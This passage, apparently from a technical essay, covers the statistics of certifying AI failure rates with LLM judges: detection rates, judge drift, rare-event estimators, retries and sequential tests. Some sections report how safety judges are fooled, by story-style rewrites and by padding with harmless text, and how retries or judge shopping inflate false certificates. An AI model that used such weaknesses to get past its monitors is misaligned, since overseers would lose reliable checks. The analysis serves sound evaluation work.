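If the same people had read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and found no failures, the limit would have been 0.3%, which is higher by a factor of s/f, or 90. The same ratio appears in *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI tools that look for hallucinated references. When few references are hallucinated, the ratio determines what share of a tool's flags are correct. The study concludes that a tool's usability depends mostly on its false-alarm rate, because people have to check the flags.

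For a clean run, the zero-failure formula still applies, with sτ in place of τ:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − sτ)

At a threshold of 0.1%, this gives 3,328 judge labels. People would check about 33 flags instead of reading 2,995 outputs.

As in the human-only test, permitting a few failures raises the power. With a threshold of 0.01% and s = 90%, a test that permits no confirmed failures needs about 33,300 judge labels, and a system that fails 0.002% of the time passes it 55% of the time. With 100,000 judge labels, the tester can permit three confirmed failures, and the same system passes 89% of the time, but the tester has about 670 more flags to check.

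The reviewers have to be reliable too. If they recognise only nine in ten of the failures the judge flags, the combined detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. The tester can measure the combined rate by sending known failures through the whole process without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

### Measuring the detection rate on known failures

The certificate now depends on a lower bound for s. Confirmed failures can't provide one, because they are by definition failures that the judge caught. Reading a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed doesn't help much either. Finding no failures in a sample of 2,995 shows only that failures make up less than 0.1% of those outputs, which is no better than the human-only test.

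The tester also cannot easily collect failures from the system itself. At a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 29,000 outputs to find 29 failures. The tester therefore has to write failures and plant them among the outputs, or take them from other systems. Kaur recommends a similar check for red-teaming, in which testers try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

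If the judge catches all k known failures, its detection rate s is at least α^(1/k) with confidence 1 − α. For example, catching 29 out of 29 shows with 95% confidence that s is at least 90%. This is the zero-failure test applied to the judge's misses, with a threshold of 10%. If the judge misses one, the tester needs 46 known failures to show the same 90% bound.

These numbers use the whole 5% error budget on s, but the tester also needs part of it for the count of confirmed failures. If each gets 2.5%, the judge must catch 36 out of 36 known failures to show that s is at least 90%, and the upper limit on r after 100,000 outputs rises from 0.0033% to 0.0041%.

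Trying several judges requires more labelled examples. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose among prompts for a judge that screens out malicious inputs. The procedure calculates exact bounds from labelled malicious and benign examples, divides the permitted error among all the candidate prompts, and selects none if none qualifies. With 5% divided equally among ten candidates, each would have to catch all 51 of 51 known failures to show a detection rate of at least 90%.

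A judge whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would catch 29 out of 29 failures less than 5% of the time. The certificate doesn't require a bound as high as 90%. The table shows the limit on r after 100,000 outputs with no confirmed failures, allowing 2.5% error for each part.

| Known failures caught | Lower bound on s | Upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 0% | none |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% | 0.15% |
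| 5 of 5 | 48% | 0.0077% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% | 0.0067% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% | 0.0041% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% | 0.0045% |

The first few known failures make a very large difference, and later ones add modest gains. In the running example, the judge caught nine out of ten known failures, which would be enough to certify a threshold of 0.01%. Doubling the number of judge labels halves the limit on r, so the tester can make up for a loose bound on s by checking more flags. All these limits assume that the judge catches the system's own failures at least as often as the known ones.

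### How veterinarians establish freedom from disease

Veterinary epidemiologists have long dealt with imperfect tests for rare conditions. To be certain that a population is free from an infection, they would have to test every animal with a perfect test, according to the *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. They therefore choose a "design prevalence", which corresponds to τ, and try to show that the true prevalence is lower.

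Many of these surveys use a method that Cameron and Baldock published in 1998. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, a study from the Netherlands, describes the method's null hypothesis as a prevalence at or above the design prevalence. A type-I error therefore means declaring an infected population free of infection. AI certification sets up its hypotheses the same way.

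The method uses the population size and the test's s and f to calculate how many animals to sample and the cut-off, which is the maximum number that may test positive. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for sampling from a finite population. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that if the number of positives is at or below the cut-off, the analyst can be, say, 95% confident that the prevalence is below the design prevalence.

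*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a simple case, a survey for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. The population was 5,000, the design prevalence was 10%, and the researchers assumed that the test had a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They needed 29 samples, all negative. An uninfected population would pass about 97% of the time, because 29 samples rarely produce a false alarm.

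At a design prevalence of 0.1%, the same test would produce about as many false alarms as detected infections, which is the problem AI judges have. To keep both error rates at 5% in a very large population, the surveyors would need to test about 16,500 animals and permit up to 23 positives. If a perfect second test could rule out every false alarm, they would need to test only about 3,060 animals and would permit no confirmed infections.

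Veterinary guidance does call for following up positive results. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, from the European Food Safety Authority, sets out a survey for a viral disease of cattle, using an antibody test with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The authority wants surveyors to follow up every positive animal and its herd. The clean-run formula above gives the survey's sample size of 106 herds for a design prevalence of 3.5% and a detection rate of 80%.

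The assumed 80% detection rate is the weak point. The rate was 83% in experiments but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. The authority kept 80% because the rate was 75% to 80% in later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. If 59% had been right, a country exactly at the design prevalence would have had an 11% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Cameron and Baldock's method treats s and f as known, so it controls the type-I error only if the assumed values are right. Using a lower bound on s when testing an AI system accounts for sampling uncertainty, but not for the possibility that s is different in the field.

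Small surveys have low statistical power. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* re-examines surveys of river blindness in several villages. In one village, researchers sampled 63 people in 2011, which was too few to reject the hypothesis of continuing infection. A sample of 93 people with the same measured prevalence would have been enough.

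### Estimating rare AI failures without counting them

Researchers have recently developed several methods for estimating the rates of rare AI failures with far fewer samples than direct counting requires. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimation (how likely such events are) from exploration (what they look like and how to find them). Certification needs an upper limit on the failure rate, with a known error rate for that limit, but few of these methods provide one.

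In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the exact binomial calculation to repeated responses to a single prompt. Their main contribution is a lower limit on the probability of a harmful response. They calculate it by searching for harmful responses and adding up the probabilities the model assigns to them. As long as the harmfulness labels are right, this limit has no sampling error, but it can only show that a model is unsafe. In one experiment, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (pieces of words), the exact binomial upper limits on the probability of a harmful answer were around 4% to 5%, and the highest lower limit was about 0.00006%.

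*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a minimum number of responses that a model will give to a prompt before its first unsafe one, even when the tester stops sampling before seeing an unsafe response. This can identify prompts that need stronger safeguards, but the guarantee covers only that number, so it doesn't limit the probability of certifying a system whose overall failure rate is too high.

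Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate but doesn't guarantee a limit on type-I error. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers altered a model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, then weighted each response to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An AI judge decided which responses were harmful, so the judge's errors carry over into the estimates.

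An unbiased estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run can still be far too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered but repeatedly copy the partly written responses that seem most likely to turn harmful. They prove that their estimate is unbiased for any sample size. For one event with a probability of about 0.0012%, their best version averaged 0.0013%, but the standard deviation was 0.0020% and about 3% of runs returned zero. Direct sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time. Because some runs still return zero, a tester who certified on the estimate alone would sometimes approve a system no matter how strict the threshold.

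*SCARCE* (2026) divides a rare event into a series of steps, each with about a 10% chance of following from the last. A one-in-a-million event then takes about six steps. If each step needs 1,000 samples, the total is 6,000, compared with about 100 million for direct sampling. The method uses a safety judge's internal representations to measure how close a response is to a violation, so it too depends on the judge.

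Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some often returned zero for the rarest events, while another tended to overestimate. Their own estimator was less biased overall, but its theoretical guarantee holds only as far as its fitted model of the network's internal activations is accurate. They suggest that cautious audits may prefer the estimator that overestimates. Overestimating is safer for certification, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the error rate.

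Other methods extrapolate from failures that are common enough to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model that developers have trained to avoid a failure. They reverse the effect of that training, and continue past that point, until the failure is common. They use about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate the failure rate at that point and how fast it is changing, then extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the model they started with. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as about 0.001%.

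That is impressive for an estimate but not precise enough for certification. In one case, the direct count gave a failure rate of 0.008%, but the upper end of the method's 95% interval was about 0.002%, so a tester with a threshold of 0.003% would have certified the model. When the researchers instead reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling, one estimate was almost 80 times too low, because the altered model rarely failed in the same way as the original. They warn that their intervals cannot cover forms of failure that never appear in the sample.

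*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from test queries to larger numbers of queries. It measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, fits a line to the ten riskiest, and forecasts that probability for the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If a tester certified a system whenever its forecast was below a threshold, a system whose true value was exactly at the threshold might pass about a third of the time.

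These methods could contribute more to certification by supplying known failures. In one example from Reichherzer and colleagues, 2,000 outputs from the original model typically contained no failures, while 1,024 outputs from the altered model contained 124. A tester could use those 124 to measure a judge's detection rate if they resemble the real system's failures. But in two of the twelve harder test cases, none of the original model's faulty programs appeared among the altered model's failures.

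## When the judge's measured error rates do not apply

The judge-corrected test and PPI both estimate the judge's behaviour from human-labelled outputs, then apply that estimate to unlabelled ones. This works only if the judge's detection rate, s, and false-alarm rate, f, are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues state this assumption. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, add that the calibration examples must be representative within each class, so the labelled failures and the labelled good outputs must each resemble the system's other outputs of the same kind.

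If the tester draws the 200 human-labelled outputs at random from the outputs being certified, the judge's measured error rates apply to those outputs by design. They may not apply if the tester reuses labels from an earlier version of the system, takes labels from a benchmark, plants failures written by someone else, or changes the judge after measuring its error rates.

### What a drop in the detection rate does

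Suppose the judge caught 90% of failures in the calibration set but catches only 70% of those in the outputs being certified. The effective threshold is then 12.9%, and a system that fails exactly 10% of the time has a flag rate of 8.8%, just above the typical cut-off of 8.6%. The test was designed to limit such a system's chance of a certificate to 5%, but the chance is 45% by the normal formula and 48% when summed over every possible calibration record.

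The table shows the effect of other changes, calculated with the normal formula. In every row, the tester measured s = 90% and f = 2%.

| Actual s | Actual f | Effective threshold | Certifies a system that fails 10% | Certifies the chatbot (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10.0% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 2% | 11.3% | 19% | 98% |
| 70% | 2% | 12.9% | 45% | 99% |
| 90% | 1% | 11.0% | 17% | 99% |
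| 90% | 5% | 6.8% | under 0.1% | 32% |

In the fourth row, the judge raises fewer false alarms than expected. This makes it a better judge, but it also makes false certification more likely, because the tester subtracts false alarms that never happened.

Collecting more outdated human labels makes the problem worse. With 2,000 labels instead of 200, the margin shrinks around the wrong value, and the 10% system passes 99.9% of the time when the judge's detection rate has fallen to 70%.

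The judge's own labels cannot reveal the change either. A flag rate of 6.4% fits a 5% failure rate with a judge that catches 90% of failures, and it fits a 6.5% failure rate with a judge that catches 70% equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for judges that compare pairs of answers. The comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for certain styles, such as elaborate answers, and 26 times as many comparisons added no information for separating the two. A small set of trusted labels helped, as did showing the judge the same content in two styles.

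### When only the share of failures changes

Some changes do not affect s and f. For example, a new version of the chatbot might make the same kinds of mistake as the old one, but more often. Lee and colleagues analyse this case and find that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid while PPI becomes biased.

They simulated the judge from their earlier example (s = 70%, f = 10%) on a system that was wrong half the time, and varied the share of wrong answers in the 200-item calibration set from 25% to 75%. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to the true failure rate throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the calibration set's share of wrong answers differed from the system's. When that share is 25%, PPI's formula estimates a failure rate of 40% instead of the true 50%.

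Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to measure the judge, so the set's share of failures doesn't matter. PPI starts from that share, and the judge's labels correct it only partly. If r_c is the failure rate in the calibration set, the bias is

(r_c − r) × (1 − λ(s − f))

Suppose the 200 human labels come from a version of the chatbot that failed 5% of the time, and the new version fails exactly 10% of the time:

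| Method | Average estimate for the new version | Probability of certifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Old human labels only | 5.0% | 84% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.70) | 8.1% | 65% |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 9.4% | 14% |
| Judge-corrected test | 10.0% | 5% |

PPI++ was the most precise method when the labels came from the system under test. When the labels come from an old version, it does worse than plain PPI because it gives less weight to the judge, which is the only source of information about the new version. A tester who must reuse old labels should prefer the judge-corrected test, provided the new version fails in the same ways as the old one.

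### When the kind of failure changes

A detection rate is an average over different kinds of failure. A judge that catches 95% of obvious failures and 45% of subtle ones has a detection rate s of 90% if nine in ten failures are obvious. If developers then train away many of the obvious failures, so that half of those remaining are subtle, s falls to 70% even though the judge has not changed.

Neither the judge-corrected test nor PPI corrects for a change in the mix of failures. The judge-corrected test certifies the 10% system about half the time, as above. Suppose PPI has a calibration set with the right share of failures, 10%, but the old mix of kinds of failure. The judge flags 8.8% of the large dataset but 10.8% of the calibration set, so PPI lowers its estimate to 8%, as if the calibration set had too many failures. It also certifies the system about half the time.

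### Replacing or rewording the judge

Testers also change the judge, often because a newer model is available. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive MiniMax releases as judges on four sets of human judgments. No judge was best on all four sets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. Accuracy fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set, and from 60% to 53% on a set of technical answers, though both drops are within sampling error.

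Yang and colleagues report accuracy, which does not determine s and f. On the chatbot's outputs, a judge with s = 70% and f = 0.95% would be 97.6% accurate, the same as the original judge. A tester who used this new judge but kept the original calibration would certify a system with a 10% failure rate about 72% of the time.

Even rewording the judge's instructions can change its error rates. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the same instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model apply them to six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, the judge called 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, but only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. The answers were the same each time, so the true failure rates were too, and the judge's error rates must have changed. Zhang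 collected no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.

The effect of rewording also varied by topic, from no change in the measured rate on harassment requests to a change of up to 39.6 percentage points on copyright requests. A calibration set with a different mix of topics could therefore give different values of s and f even with the same instructions.

### Changes of style and hostile outputs

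Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, then had another model rewrite the responses in new styles. People who labelled the rewritten versions from scratch agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The judges were less consistent, especially when the responses read like stories. The last column below shows the effective threshold if a tester measured the judge's error rates on the original responses and then certified a system that writes in the story style.

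| Judge | Missed failures, original → story | False alarms, original → story | Effective threshold when τ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 29% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 38% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 18% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 3% |

LLaMA Guard still catches nearly every harmful response, but a six-point rise in false alarms would make it useless for certification because almost no system could pass. For the other three judges, the changes in detection and false alarms both raise the effective threshold. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 responses of each kind. For instance, HarmBench's false alarms fell from 11 responses to seven.

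Deliberate interference caused far more errors. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard missed every harmful response and LLaMA Guard missed 28%. HarmBench's judge withstood that attack, but adding a long enough harmless passage to the end of each response made it miss 94% of the harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined responses that real attacks had produced. It compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

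The near-chance accuracy was measured only on responses that another judge had already flagged and people then labelled. This sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the study doesn't measure s and f over all of a system's outputs. It is better evidence that a judge's error rates vary from one system and attack to the next.

A false-alarm rate measured on single responses does not apply to tests that count a prompt as a failure if any of many attempts succeeds. Some attacks try a request up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 87% of the time.

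### Errors that the judge shares with the system

A judge is most likely to miss a failure it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

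This makes s depend on both the judge and the system. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and is wrong on half of the questions that the system gets wrong. If the two give the same answer to 33% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge misses 17% of the system's failures and s is 83%. At 60% agreement, s is 70%. Two related Llama models in the study agreed 97% of the time, which would lower s to about 52%. As expected, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider. They recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model.

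On open-ended tasks, the equivalent problem is that judges may favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges did so, even after adjusting for quality. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, which is reassuring for a leaderboard but not for a certificate, because a certificate depends on the absolute rate. The effect can also be small. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping same-vendor judges from a mixed panel changed no ranking and moved scores by at most 0.016.

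A panel of judges can be only slightly more accurate than a single judge. When Yang and colleagues took the majority verdict from repeated samples of the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one sample to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Changing the type of judge may not make the errors independent either. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

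### Human labels have error rates too

Every correction so far treats the human labels as the truth, but a person is also a judge with some s and f. Suppose people mislabel 3% of outputs at random, in both directions. The chatbot, which really fails 5% of the time, then appears to fail 7.7% of the time:

0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.077

The system's chance of passing the exact human-only test falls from 80% to about 23%. People label about 15 of 200 outputs as failures, but nearly six of those are good.

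Those mislabelled outputs also distort the measurement of the judge. A judge with a true detection rate of 90% correctly passes almost all of them, but each pass counts as a miss, so its measured detection rate is 57%. If half the outputs in the calibration set were failures, the measured rate would be 87% with the same judge and labellers. Because the measured rate now depends on the share of outputs that are failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction no longer protects against a change in that share.

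Random human errors mostly keep good systems from being certified, but errors that people share with the judge let bad systems pass. Suppose a system fails 12% of the time, and a quarter of those failures, 3% of all outputs, are so subtle that both people and the judge miss them. Both will then put the failure rate at 9%. If the maximum allowed rate is between 9% and 12%, the system will be certified given enough labels, and the data will not reveal the mistake.

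If three people labelled each output and their mistakes were independent, taking the majority verdict would reduce a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. It would also triple the cost of labelling, and it wouldn't resolve disagreements about what counts as a failure. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers marked a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A rule that required usable instructions would give the same model a lower failure rate. Disagreement can be substantial. On the technical answers that Yang and colleagues studied, the best judge agreed with people more (κ = 0.62) than people agreed with one another (κ = 0.56).

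A certificate is therefore relative to a labelling rule, and should state that rule. Lee and colleagues suggest that where people persistently disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments. Feng and colleagues propose that future models treat the truth as something nobody observes directly. Choi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect human labels, but any such correction needs information about the labellers' errors, just as the original method needed information about the judge's.

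### Checks that help

The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate the judge for each system, using human labels for a random sample of the outputs under test. The tester should choose the judge's model version, instructions and software beforehand and keep them unchanged, because changing any of them produces a different judge. The handling of unreadable verdicts also affects the error rates. In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the judge's replies could not be parsed. If software recorded such replies as passes, a detection rate of 90% would drop to about 86%.

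A quick spot check is a poor substitute for recalibration. Suppose the tester has the judge label ten new failures and recalibrates only if the judge catches seven or fewer. If s has dropped from 90% to 70%, this check detects the drop 62% of the time. With 50 new failures and a threshold of 40 or fewer caught, it detects the drop 96% of the time and raises a false alarm about 2% of the time when s is still 90%. But finding 50 failures in the chatbot's outputs takes about 1,000 human labels, five times the original budget.

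Full recalibration can also cancel the savings in human labels that justified using the judge. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to exam questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than estimating accuracy directly in only six of the 56 pairings, and that comparison left out the work of finding enough failures. Fresh labels also cover only the behaviour that the tester samples, so the guarantee does not extend to a system that behaves differently under test or after certification.

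Measuring s and f separately in each stratum protects against a change in the mix of outputs. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long responses separately, then weighting the results by how common each type is. Strata must be defined by features visible in every output, such as length, topic or style. "Subtle failures" cannot be a stratum, because a person has to read the output to identify one. Each stratum also needs its own known failures, and the chatbot's ten would be too few to divide among several strata.

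If neither is affordable, the tester can certify against the worst plausible detection rate. The tester measures the judge on known failures in several styles and from several systems, and picks a floor that s is unlikely to fall below. The safest assumption about false alarms is that there are none, so every flag counts as a real failure. A system on the threshold then has a flag rate of at least

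floor × τ = 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

for a floor of 70%. After a small margin for sampling error in 100,000 judge labels, the cut-off is 6.9%. The chatbot's flag rate is 6.4%, so it still passes, and the certificate no longer relies on a measured value of f. With the same judge, a system that fails 6% of the time would have a flag rate of 7.3% and go without, although it meets the 10% standard. If the floor were 65% or lower, the chatbot would usually fail too.

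The floor on the judge's detection rate has to hold for the outputs being certified. Results from Eiras and colleagues suggest that a 70% floor may be too high for some judges after a change of style alone. WildGuard's detection rate was zero on text written to fool it, and no system can pass with a floor of zero.

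## How many certified systems are unsafe

The significance level α limits how often an unsafe system, one at or above the threshold, gets a certificate. It does not by itself limit the share of certified systems that are unsafe, which also depends on the test's power and on what share of the submitted systems are unsafe.

### From the error rate to the share

Let π be the share of applicants that are unsafe. Unsafe systems with certificates then make up at most απ of all applicants, and safe systems with certificates make up power × (1 − π), so

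share of certified systems that are unsafe = απ / (απ + power × (1 − π))

Suppose 1,000 systems apply and half are unsafe. With α = 5% and 84% power, the tester certifies 25 unsafe systems and 420 safe ones, so about 6% of the certificates are false. With 20% power, the tester certifies the same 25 unsafe systems but only 100 safe ones, and the share rises to 20%.

| Unsafe applicants (π) | α = 5%, power 20% | α = 5%, power 84% | α = 1%, power 84% |
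|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 69% | 35% | 10% |

Low power makes certificates less trustworthy, although it is usually thought of as the developer's problem. A tester who replaces the 200-label test with a clean run of 29 outputs keeps α at 5% and uses 171 fewer labels. The chatbot would then pass only 23% of the time, so a certificate from the shorter test would be much weaker evidence of safety.

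A good judge can also reduce the share of certified systems that are unsafe. By the normal formula, the judge-corrected test has 84% power at α = 1%, while the human-only test reaches that power only at α = 5%. If 90% of applicants are unsafe, switching to the judge-corrected test lowers the share of certificates that go to unsafe systems from 35% to 10%. That holds only if the judge-corrected test limits false certification to 1%, which is hard to guarantee with ten known failures.

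The formula assumes the worst case, in which every unsafe system is exactly on the threshold. A system that fails 12% of the time passes the exact 200-label test only about 0.35% of the time. If 90% of applicants were such systems and the rest were like the chatbot, about 4% of certificates would be false. But developers who stop improving a system once it seems good enough may well end up near the threshold.

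Nobody knows π, but a certifier can see what share of applicants pass. False certificates go to at most α of all applicants, so their share of all certificates is at most α divided by the pass rate. If half of a large pool of applicants pass at α = 5%, on average at most 10% of the certificates are false. If only 6% pass, the limit is 83%, so most of the certificates could be false.

### Trying again until the system passes

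The guarantee that Feng and colleagues prove covers one system taking one test. A developer who fails can apply again with new outputs, or with a new version that is no better. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, a system on the threshold passes at least one of ten attempts with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A system on the threshold has probably passed by its fourteenth attempt. If half of the applicants are on the threshold, the rest are like the chatbot, and each may try up to ten times, about 29% of certified systems will be unsafe. Retries help worse systems much less. A system that fails 12% of the time has about a 3.5% chance of passing in ten attempts.

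A developer can also get several chances from one application by trying different judges, prompts or test sets and submitting the best result. Five judges on three test sets give 15 results. If these were independent, a system on the threshold would pass at least once 54% of the time. Shared outputs or judges would lower that figure, but it could still be far above 5%.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined how the choice of model and prompt affects research conclusions, using 18 language models, 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% for small models and 31% even for those with at least 70 billion parameters. Using 100 human labels controlled false positives better than using 100,000 labels from language models.

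### One calibration set for many systems

Because the judge-corrected test can use error rates measured on another system, a certifier could measure the judge once and use the result for every applicant. This changes how false certificates are distributed, even if the judge errs equally often on every applicant.

Suppose 100 systems are exactly on the threshold. If each has its own calibration set, about five get false certificates, and more than ten rarely do. If they all share one set and judge labels are plentiful, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 pass and a 95% chance that none do.

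The unlucky calibration set described earlier put the cut-off at 11.4%, so every system with a failure rate up to about 10.6% would get a certificate. If half the applicants were at the threshold and half were like the chatbot, half the certificates in that batch would be false.

Replacing the set regularly limits how many systems a bad set can affect, but each replacement requires 200 human labels. The certifier could also use a stricter α for a shared set. At 1%, the chance of a bad batch falls from 5% to 1%, while the chatbot's chance of passing falls from 95% to 84%. The certifier doesn't need to divide α by the number of systems, because the shared set makes them pass or fail together.

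### Counting every attempt

Dividing α by the number of attempts does work for retries. With ten attempts, this Bonferroni correction gives each a significance level of 0.5%, so the exact test allows 9 failures in 200 instead of 12. The chatbot's chance of passing a given attempt falls from 80% to 45%. By the normal approximation, 80% power then requires about 366 labels instead of 184.

Bonferroni's correction is still valid when attempts share data, but it is then stricter than necessary. Arawjo warns that researchers often apply it to comparisons that use the same items and are therefore strongly dependent.

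If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the tester can give each attempt a smaller share of the 5% than the one before, such as 2.5%, then 1.25%. The chatbot would pass the first attempt 70% of the time. By the tenth, the exact test would allow only 5 failures, and the chatbot would pass 6% of the time.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a budget for programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves. In each round, the method compares several new versions with the current one and accepts at most one. It splits the round's error allowance among the versions, and the allowances for all rounds add up to at most α. It can also reuse earlier scores to predict new ones, as long as it fixes the predictions before drawing the random order in which it reads the tasks. On six recorded series of rounds, it made no wrong decisions and needed only 19.4% of the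 possible scores on average. The guarantee covers the fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't show how an accepted program will do on new inputs.

Registering the test in advance does not reduce its statistical power. The developer records the system version, judge, source of inputs, number of labels and cut-off before seeing any results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, likewise has the authority fix the acceptable failure probability before the developer tests. Registration prevents developers from choosing the best of several analyses, but it limits retries only if the register also lists failed and abandoned attempts. Registration also makes a flawed test harder to fix once it has begun.

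### Tests that can stop at any time

A tester could instead keep adding labels and check the pooled result along the way. With an ordinary test, these repeated checks raise the chance of false certification. If the tester checks ten times at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level, a system on the threshold passes about 17% of the time. With unlimited checks it is certain to pass eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

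Sequential tests solve this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative score that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running score that keeps this property no matter when the tester stops. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the tester can certify as soon as the score reaches 20.

For the chatbot, a simple version starts at 1 and compares two failure rates, 5% and 10%. Each good output multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. For a system exactly on the threshold, the average multiplier is

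0.90 × 1.056 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. However many labels the developer buys, such a system has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, provided that the score never restarts at 1.

This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. A system with no failures needs 56 outputs to pass instead of 29, and the chatbot passes within 200 labels about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the exact test. However, the chatbot would earn a certificate by the 139th label in half of its tests. If the tester continues past 200, the chatbot always passes eventually, after about 180 labels on average. Because the comparison is set at 5%, systems that fail more than about 7.2% of the time tend to lose score even though they qualify.

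Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose a way to keep more of the power. After each observation, the tester calculates the probability that the planned fixed-size test would end in a certificate if the remaining outputs came from a system on the threshold. If that probability is high enough, the tester stops and certifies. In the exact 200-label test, the probability starts at 3.2%, so for a system on the threshold it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 64%. The tester could certify at 64% without losing power, because the exact test uses only part of its 5% allowance for false certification.

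### Sequential tests with a judge

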